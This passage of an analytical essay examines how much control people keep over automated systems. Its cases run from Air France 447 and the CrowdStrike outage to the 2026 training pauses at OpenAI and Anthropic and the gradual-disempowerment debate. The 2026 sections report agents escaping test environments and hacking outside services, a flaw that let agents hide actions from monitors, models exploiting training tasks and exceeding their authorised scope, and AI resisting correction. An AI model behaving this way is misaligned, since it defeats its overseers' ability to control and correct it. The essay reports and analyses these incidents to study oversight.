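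These findings partly agree with the experiments. On their days without AI, the Polish doctors may have had the same problem as the people in Liu and colleagues' fraction trials, who did worse as soon as the AI was removed. The GPS results resemble those of Casner and colleagues, whose pilots could still handle the aircraft but had trouble keeping track of where they were. The Norwegian results are a reason not to assume that every user is affected, since the experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage.

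The observational studies covered longer periods and higher stakes than the experiments. The GPS study followed some drivers for three years, and patients could have developed cancer from an adenoma that a doctor missed. The Claude study also covers decisions about families and relationships, which researchers could hardly assign to people at random.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some doctors would use AI for a few months while others worked without it, and then the groups would swap. Researchers could learn much more about the cause of any drop in detection if they also recorded how long each doctor spent looking, and measured unaided detection in the first days after AI use ended and again a month later. If the drop disappeared as soon as doctors slowed down, that would suggest they had been making less effort, whereas a drop that continued for weeks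 despite careful examinations would be much better evidence of lost skill.

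## What happens when a system fails or people try to stop it

The Polish doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study knew they would work some days without AI. People who lose a system without warning find out much more abruptly whether they can manage without it. When people try to stop a system, the attempt shows how much control their formal authority gives them in practice. Failures and attempts to stop a system test effective control more directly than a trial can, because someone has to live with the consequences.

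### An autopilot that switched itself off

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot can't work with inconsistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain rested.

The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the rest in its final report of July 2012. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to almost 38,000, lost speed and stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot identified the stall. The captain came back after about a minute and a half and did not identify it either. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds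 after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The autopilot had stopped without anyone ordering it to. The pilots had full formal authority, the aircraft still responded to its controls, and the airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute. But the pilots did not understand what the aircraft was doing, which is the kind of knowledge Bainbridge expected automation to erode. They may never have acquired the skill, however, because the BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

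The automation that was still running added to the confusion, and losing all of it at once might have been easier to understand. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought they might have persuaded the crew that their actions were correct. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated such low readings as invalid. When the pilot tried lowering the nose, which was the way out of the stall, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

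The BEA also looked at 13 earlier cases in which an A330 or the similar A340 lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising altitude. Those crews stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from a few who descended on purpose, and none of them crashed. So most crews could cope with the same failure, and one accident doesn't establish that pilots in general had lost control of their aircraft. Airlines still use autopilots for almost all of a long flight, but regulators have since asked them to give pilots more practice flying without one.

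### Paper in the surgery and paper at the airport

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file made Windows crash, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. These were under 1% of Windows machines, but many were used by airlines, hospitals and banks.

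CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected any computer that had not yet received it. But computers that could no longer start couldn't receive a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Customers could test new versions of the Falcon program before installing them, but they had no such control over files of this type, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since let customers decide when to accept these files.

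In England, the failure disrupted EMIS, the system that most general practices used for appointments and patient records. The National Health Service already had a procedure for this. Doctors used paper records and wrote prescriptions by hand, and patients could still telephone. Consultations continued, but more slowly, and practices had a backlog afterwards.

Airlines could do some jobs on paper too, and staff at a few Indian airports wrote out boarding passes by hand. But Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while American Airlines, which also used CrowdStrike, was close to normal by the weekend. Delta said its crew-tracking software could not process so many changes, even after Delta restarted it. Thousands of pilots and cabin crew were in the wrong cities. Each crew needed an aircraft it was qualified to fly and enough legal working hours left, and every assignment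 changed which others were possible.

This suggests that paper works best for tasks that people can do one at a time. A doctor can treat a patient from a paper file without knowing what is happening in the next room. An airline that wanted a manual fallback for crew scheduling would probably have to fly fewer routes or keep many more crews in reserve, which would cost money every day.

The comparison is rough because Delta and American also used different scheduling software. Nobody has compared otherwise similar organisations with and without fallbacks. In 2025 Jeffrey Tully and colleagues reported disrupted services at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, about a third. But they detected the failures by scanning the hospitals' networks from outside, so they couldn't see how well the staff coped.

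Others bore most of the losses from CrowdStrike's mistake. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover no more than a fifth of it. Delta put its loss at $500 million and sued. Passengers lost days of their time. Yet CrowdStrike reported later in 2024 that it was keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue. Customers may have found it too hard to leave, or they may still have thought Falcon was the best product.

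### Sweden changes sides

Swedes used to drive on the left, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. Most Swedish cars also had the steering wheel on the left, which is better for driving on the right. This was a clear case of lock-in, because a driver who changed sides alone would have risked a head-on collision.

In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. The result was only advisory, and in 1963 parliament voted to switch to the right, allowing four years for preparation. A national commission ran a large publicity campaign. Workers altered or replaced about 360,000 road signs, and bus companies bought new vehicles or cut doors into the other side of old ones. Some cities gave up their trams. In the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967, only essential traffic could use the roads. At 4:50 a.m. everyone still driving had to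 stop, cross carefully to the right-hand side and wait there until 5:00.

The change cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor for each person in Sweden. Motorists paid for it through a special vehicle tax. There were 125 reported road accidents the following Monday, compared with between 130 and 198 on earlier Mondays. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968. Drivers were presumably more careful until they got used to the new side.

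In Arthur's model, and in the version of it with users who can switch, nobody wants to switch first. Sweden's parliament solved this problem by making all drivers move from the left side of the road to the right at the same minute. Swedes still drive on the right because no driver gains by switching alone, which is also what had kept them on the left.

A government that wanted to undo another kind of lock-in could learn from this, but Sweden had several advantages. Drivers kept almost all of their skills. Few businesses other than the tram companies depended on the old rule. The government had authority over every driver in the country. It also had to change only a rule of the road, which was much easier than getting Swedes to drive less would have been.

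### The model that came back

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-5 model on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT the same day, including GPT-4o. It didn't need anyone's permission to do this, but thousands of users complained. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, while others missed its warm manner and wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

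OpenAI had the same legal rights and technical ability on 8 August as on 7 August. The only change was that it knew more about how using them would hurt the company. A single customer could do little except cancel a $20-a-month subscription, but together customers could embarrass OpenAI in the week of its biggest launch of the year.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had made newer models the default and offered GPT-4o only to subscribers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Keeping the model had also become a greater legal risk, because families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged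 their relatives to kill themselves.

The protest therefore only delayed the withdrawal, by about six months. OpenAI paid to run an old model during that time, and the people most attached to it lost it in the end. The company regained effective control mainly by waiting until fewer people used the product.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, could find and exploit flaws in software. Agents broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. Anthropic then checked its own tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

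Both companies stopped some of their work. Half of the stoppages in the table below affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. One affected pretraining, the earlier and more expensive stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The others affected research use, outside tests and a planned release.

| What the company stopped | For how long | What happened next |
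|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research use of its leading models in runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with different limits for different projects | Some work resumed quickly, and much of the work on its Astra model was still waiting in mid-August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
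| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From September | OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Some weeks | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
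| Anthropic: reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Still waiting in early December |

The details of the summer stoppages come mostly from the companies, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

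None of these stoppages was total. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and other research, and kept offering its products. On 1 September it announced that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. It began releasing Astra two days later, with limits on the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The large training run it had held up until 28 August was for future versions of Astra.

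The broadest stop came in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. The AP's report that month tied the decision to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. But OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

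During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. This is evidence that the pause did some good, but also a reason to doubt that the danger was over. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs.

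OpenAI had developed GPT-6.1 Astra far enough to plan a public release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November, still cites it as an example of a model the company was holding back. Customers had never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so, unlike the users of GPT-4o, they had nothing to give up.

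### Who could order a pause, and what it cost

The companies ordered all of these pauses themselves. At OpenAI, employees who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An internal advisory group may review larger decisions about risk, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would reverse the usual practice, in which a run continues unless people have a reason to stop it.

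The authority to pause is useful only to someone who knows there is a problem. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and that nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic could have stopped its tests at any time during those months but did not know that it should, which is the loss of control that Aghion and Tirole described.

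OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It did not give a total cost, but estimated that its ongoing monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the September pause did hurt the company competitively, and cited it as an example of how hard such decisions are for a company that doesn't know its rivals' standards.

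Anthropic had already made other disruptive changes that year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing the model had learned to exploit flaws in its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Getting a model later or with fewer features presumably hurt customers too, but much less than losing a service they already used would have.

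Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay to pretraining on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. It also reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with security by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Its author still believes the delay is real because Anthropic disclosed it in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The post also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. That rise doesn't show what investors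 thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares.

### Pausing while competitors continue

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The two insurers use the same reasoning when they drop their reviewers, because neither can afford to be the only one keeping them.

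Anthropic stopped several kinds of work later that year anyway, so it didn't need the old promise to pause. But the November delay is also consistent with the new policy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. A six-month pause would put the company well behind unless its competitors also stopped.

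Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable, so that each model doesn't immediately speed up work on the next. Safety work is exempt. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) observes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. On that reading, the difference is a rough measure of how much this pressure matters, since Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if everyone else has to wait too. But Anthropic gives up nothing by recommending a long wait until a law requires it, so the comparison may overstate its willingness to wait.

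Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing development. In September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) described a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Amodei then published a plan with three steps: evaluators working inside each company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and an approach to China. Altman supported the idea of pacing and said it would be worth its drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead, so they would give up less by supporting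 one than by stopping alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to slow AI development enough to work safely, but he calls pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause research now to gain time to negotiate one.

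This disagreement is partly about how hard the safety problem is. A company's existing lead may be long enough if the problem takes six weeks to solve, but no company has a lead long enough to help if it takes ten years. Amodei's argument that a pause is infeasible also depends on what other people do. Swedish drivers could have made the same argument about switching sides of the road until parliament set a date for everyone to switch.

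### Whether the pauses refute the claim of inertia

Companies in a race can sometimes stop, contrary to a strong version of the claim, which holds that they can't stop at all. In 2026, two of the leading developers interrupted training several times without an order from any court or regulator. They resumed only after making changes, including a ban on internet access that had not applied to OpenAI's earlier training.

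The pauses are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that stopping gets harder the longer the stop lasts or the more people it affects. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly paused work on future models, while customers went on using the existing ones. The only popular service that either company removed in these cases was GPT-4o, which was back within days. This is only one case, but it suggests that withdrawing a product people already rely on is harder than postponing one they haven't seen.

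The pauses also had the limited aim of making it safer for the companies to carry on. Sovacool and colleagues call this kind of change reconfiguration, in which the people in charge alter a system and keep control of it. A company that could stop for 11 days to repair its defences might be unable to stop for good if the repairs didn't work.

It's also unclear how much the companies gave up. They had good commercial reasons to avoid another attack by their own agents. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by doing so in November. An escaped agent that damaged a hospital or a bank could have cost either company far more than pausing training for a few weeks. If pausing was the profitable choice, the pause shows that managers could act on their own judgment, but not that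 they would accept a serious loss.

We also can't tell whether pausing is becoming harder, because we would need to compare the costs of similar pauses in different years, and neither company has published the cost of even one. We can't use the lengths of OpenAI's pauses instead. Its 11-day pause in September covered more of its work than its two-week pause in the summer, so the shorter pause may well have cost more.

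The evidence shows that these companies have at least some control over their own development. OpenAI was able to stop most work on its strongest models for 11 days, and Anthropic was able to postpone pretraining for several weeks. Nobody has tested whether either company could stop for longer than its lead over competitors, withdraw its main products, or obey an outside order to stop. Anthropic may provide some evidence in January, when Amodei has to decide whether its security is good enough to begin pretraining. A further delay would be especially informative if a competitor had just released a better model.

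## What the evidence implies for control over advanced AI

When Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in 2026, people at both companies had noticed a problem and still had time to act on it. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the operators of a fast machine might not know enough to spot a problem or have time to act on it. Later writers have extended his worry from single machines to whole societies.

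### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the assumption, common at the time, that machines must stay under human control because people had built them. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only after the machine had finished. By then it could be too late to intervene, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work.

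In another of his examples, a man programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months late that he should have stopped. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day that nobody will buy, a six-month delay leaves him with about 18 million. If he doubles the factory's speed but gets his sales figures no sooner, he ends up with about 36 million. The damage depends on how fast the machine works and how long people take to notice and respond.

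An off switch is little use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to press it. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his limbs. Anthropic was in this position in 2026 until it noticed its models' break-ins.

Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their makers came from an IBM program that played draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat Arthur Samuel, who had programmed it. Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In an extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote.

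Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about automation itself. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel endorsed Wiener's remark that machines had long been taking over human functions. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel wanted them to take over more, and said people should delegate some perplexing problems to them.

Samuel's reply works against Wiener's comparison of an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate his Roman master. But it doesn't affect the bottle factory example, where the only intention is the owner's. An owner who orders maximum output also unknowingly orders whatever the machine must do to achieve it. Samuel had at least written the rules his program followed, whereas today's developers write a training procedure and then test the resulting model to find out what it does. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and this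 is true whether or not the agents had anything like a will.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take power. They say institutions serve people partly because people can pressure them, by voting, striking or taking their custom elsewhere, but also because institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Companies therefore have to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order.

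Two British coal strikes provide a rough before-and-after comparison. In the winter of 1973–74, miners banned overtime and then went on strike. The government limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week, called an election and lost office. When miners went on strike again in 1984, power stations had large stocks of coal and some miners kept working. The strike failed after a year. Miners could still stop work, but the country could manage longer without them.

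Kulveit and colleagues rely on a different example, the "rentier states" that get their income from oil and can ignore their citizens. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil had not generally made countries less democratic, and Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it had since the 1970s. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff their schools and army, so Norway does not show what happens when a government hardly needs its people.

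Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Kulveit and colleagues say governments provided public education because they depended on capable citizens. But Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, has argued that governments often expanded primary schooling to make people obedient.

The argument's second claim is that AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to decide what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. The evidence on lock-in and dependence can't support this claim, because every system it covers needed people. Ireland's hospitals kept treating patients without computers because the staff were still there. Miners, technologists and pilots could all slow down, refuse or take over by hand. Operators who can do this have some leverage over a system even when they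 can't leave it. If AI did their jobs, they would lose that leverage, and nobody has seen this happen across a whole society.

Replacing people might weaken some kinds of inertia, though. Much of the momentum that Hughes described came from engineers and managers whose skills would lose value if a system changed. An automated system has fewer such people to defend it, although its owners and customers may defend it just as hard.

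People could lose influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose most households together receive all wages and a quarter of the income from capital. In an economy of 100 where wages are 60%, they get 60 + 10 = 70. If AI expands the economy to 500 and reduces wages to 10% of it, they get 50 + 112.5 = 162.5. Their income has more than doubled, but their share of all income has fallen from 70% to 32.5%, and companies have less reason to care what they want.

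The same numbers show how this could turn into what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs. The supply of land is fixed, so if everyone spends the same share of their income on it, these households' share of the land also falls from 70% to 33%. They have less than half the land they had before, despite being richer. The result depends on who owns the capital, which a government could change. If these households owned 70% of the capital, their share of income would rise slightly instead.

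Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to reward delegating to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than its rivals, and a country that does so may be weaker than its neighbours. This is Dafoe's selection mechanism applied to AI. They add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, even before it can do them. Ascension lost much of its skill with paper charts in a similar way.

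This is the step that the earlier evidence supports best, but only under certain conditions. Share traders spent heavily just to keep up with one another, and the software company that He and colleagues studied let human review fall behind. But in the insurers' dilemma the pressure disappears if mistakes cost enough, and the pauses of 2026 show that even close rivals sometimes stop. Without evidence on how much oversight costs in each industry, Kulveit and colleagues go too far in saying that those who resist the pressure will eventually be displaced.

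Their account of culture relies on a similar idea about dependence. In the past, ideas needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI could spread ideas without that limit. A small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the text that companies use to train models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in another company's model. The evidence for this part of the argument is thin, because the harm was slight, people did most of the spreading, and Sharma and colleagues' conversation data contain few cases of people clearly handing over their judgment.

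The last part of the argument is that trouble in one area spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax its owners and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". The difficulty is real but not necessarily fatal, because retired people already live partly on state pensions and governments are often afraid to cut them. That comparison is limited, however, because pensioners vote in societies that still need workers.

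Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. The history of large systems gives little support for this. Swedish drivers switched to the other side of the road, and American cities replaced their streetcars. Even in Park and colleagues' model, people regain their skills once they practise. In each case, people who wanted a change could still bring it about. The argument for permanence therefore depends on people losing their leverage everywhere at once, and that claim has the least evidence.

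### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that scenarios like this one contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them watch their own decline without organising against it. He finds this implausible because disruptive technology has often provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s.

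Jedlička says the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, but he could have given more weight to the farm labourers' revolt. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians he cites, thought that it was the most effective machine-breaking of the century and that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Poor and badly organised workers apparently slowed the adoption of a technology that their employers wanted.

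Resistance to AI has already begun, from hunger strikes to attempts to corrupt training data. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government can restrict AI when it wants to. If some countries keep people in charge, others will have an example to copy.

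Predictions can affect whether they come true. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI will take away people's power might instead lead them to prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that the expectation of advanced AI sets off before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt but quickly dismiss it. They argue that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it with machines instead of police officers who might refuse to help. They also discuss checks and balances between institutions, mainly to explain how these could fail. Jedlička is right that a forecast needs some estimate of how often such resistance works.

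But in his examples, the screenwriters won because the studios needed scripts, and the farmers had to live among the labourers whose wages they were cutting. Both cases support Kulveit and colleagues' idea that people have power when others need them. Timing probably matters most. A backlash could change the course of AI if it comes while companies and governments still need most people, but it might fail if it comes later.

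Jedlička thinks that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a government that suppressed the revolt might end up stronger. He does not claim that resistance will come in time. He also expects people who earn their living from AI to form a political bloc that defends it, which is close to what Hughes observed in electricity companies. Revolutions usually surprise even the people who take part in them, so the absence of one today is weak evidence about the next ten years.

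### How much time slow adoption would leave

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt these scenarios for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and production methods around it. The two expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

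The number of people who use a technology can also be a misleading measure of its adoption. About 40% of American adults said in August 2024 that they used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control an AI system without outwitting it. An operator can restrict its access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic stops, much as engineers do with other dangerous machinery. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. If so, people would remain useful and would keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

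Data from 2026 suggest that adoption has been much faster in software than this account implies. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites an analysis of over 129,000 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between 16% and 23% of them had adopted AI coding agents within months of the tools' general release. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI was writing most code changes less than a year after managers had set their target. But software is unusually easy to start with, because programmers can test code before using it and undo many mistakes, so these figures don't refute a forecast about hospitals or courts.

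Programmers' work is changing roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes a six-month survey of professional developers in which 82% were spending less time writing code, and work was moving towards checking what AI had written. Most reported being more productive, but the share who said that some aspect of their working experience had got worse rose from 14% to 27%. Together with the falling share of code that people review at He and colleagues' company, this suggests that controlling AI's work is becoming a bigger part of programmers' jobs, but that they are not necessarily keeping up with what it produces.

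Rapid change in software may also affect organisations that adopt AI slowly. A hospital that never uses an AI agent may still buy its records system from a company that does. CrowdStrike's faulty file disrupted GP practices in England in a similarly indirect way.

Slow adoption would help by giving governments time to make rules and workers time to retrain, but only if they use that time before the system becomes hard to change. Gradual disempowerment is itself a slow process, and London's muddle of electricity suppliers grew up over decades without becoming any easier to fix.

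### Cheaper software and a new supplier

AI might also make some systems easier to leave. In early 2026, investors feared that companies would use AI to write their own software and stop renting it from suppliers. An index of American software companies fell by about 25% in three months. Klotz uses economic theory, rather than data on what companies have done, to examine whether this fear makes sense.

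Klotz thinks it does for simple internal tools and for programs that give a company an advantage over its competitors. A company that can write a replacement in weeks has less to fear from a supplier that raises its prices. He expects very little change in banks' core systems or the software that runs large companies' accounts and supply chains, because these are complex and heavily regulated.

By the usual estimate, running and maintaining software takes 60–80% of its lifetime cost, so even if AI made writing the code free, the total would fall by only 20–40%. AI can also reduce maintenance costs, but a company that builds its own software has to pay for mistakes that a supplier would otherwise have had to fix.

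Using AI to make software cheaper does not solve the coordination problem in the kind of lock-in Arthur described. A hospital with a free records system could still be unable to exchange files with neighbouring hospitals, unless AI also made it easy to translate between formats.

Software suppliers can also use AI, by adding assistants that learn a customer's habits. A customer who leaves would lose what the assistant has learned. Companies that use AI to write their own software come to depend on the AI provider, which sets the price of each use and may see their code and plans. Klotz believes that this dependence is usually weaker than dependence on a software supplier, because the company owns its code and can take it to another AI provider. The company can also run an openly available model on its own computers, if it accepts somewhat worse results.

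I would put less weight on ownership of the code than Klotz does.

If an AI wrote most of a company's software and nobody there understands it, the company has formal authority over the software but may have little effective control. Schieferdecker cites a study of 304,362 AI-written changes to public software projects, which found that the changes had introduced 484,606 problems. Nearly nine in ten were "code smells", clumsy structure that makes a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. About a quarter of the problems were still there in the latest version the researchers examined. Her summary gives no comparable figure for human programmers, who also write clumsy code, so these numbers don't show that AI is worse.

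AI could therefore help a company escape lock-in to an old supplier if the company keeps people who can read its code and judge a replacement. If it has let those people go, it may only become locked in to a new supplier.

### AI systems that resist correction

Everything in the gradual disempowerment argument could happen with AI systems that do exactly what their users ask. That a system might work against attempts to correct it is a separate problem, and evidence that people depend on AI doesn't show that AI resists correction. A system could resist correction without hating anyone or wanting power for its own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that staying in operation or gaining resources could be useful for many goals, though it doesn't follow that every capable system will seek them.

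The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats the two subjects separately. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report said in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working independently. It also said that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

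Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. The company could still stop them, so this was not loss of control in the report's sense, but it makes the February judgment about capabilities look less certain.

The report's section on human autonomy describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people too ready to accept a machine's suggestions. This evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study, whose results have several other possible explanations. The report's claim is much more modest than Kulveit and colleagues'. Their argument depends on connections between subjects that the report discusses separately, such as autonomy and jobs, so evidence about each one alone can't confirm or refute it.

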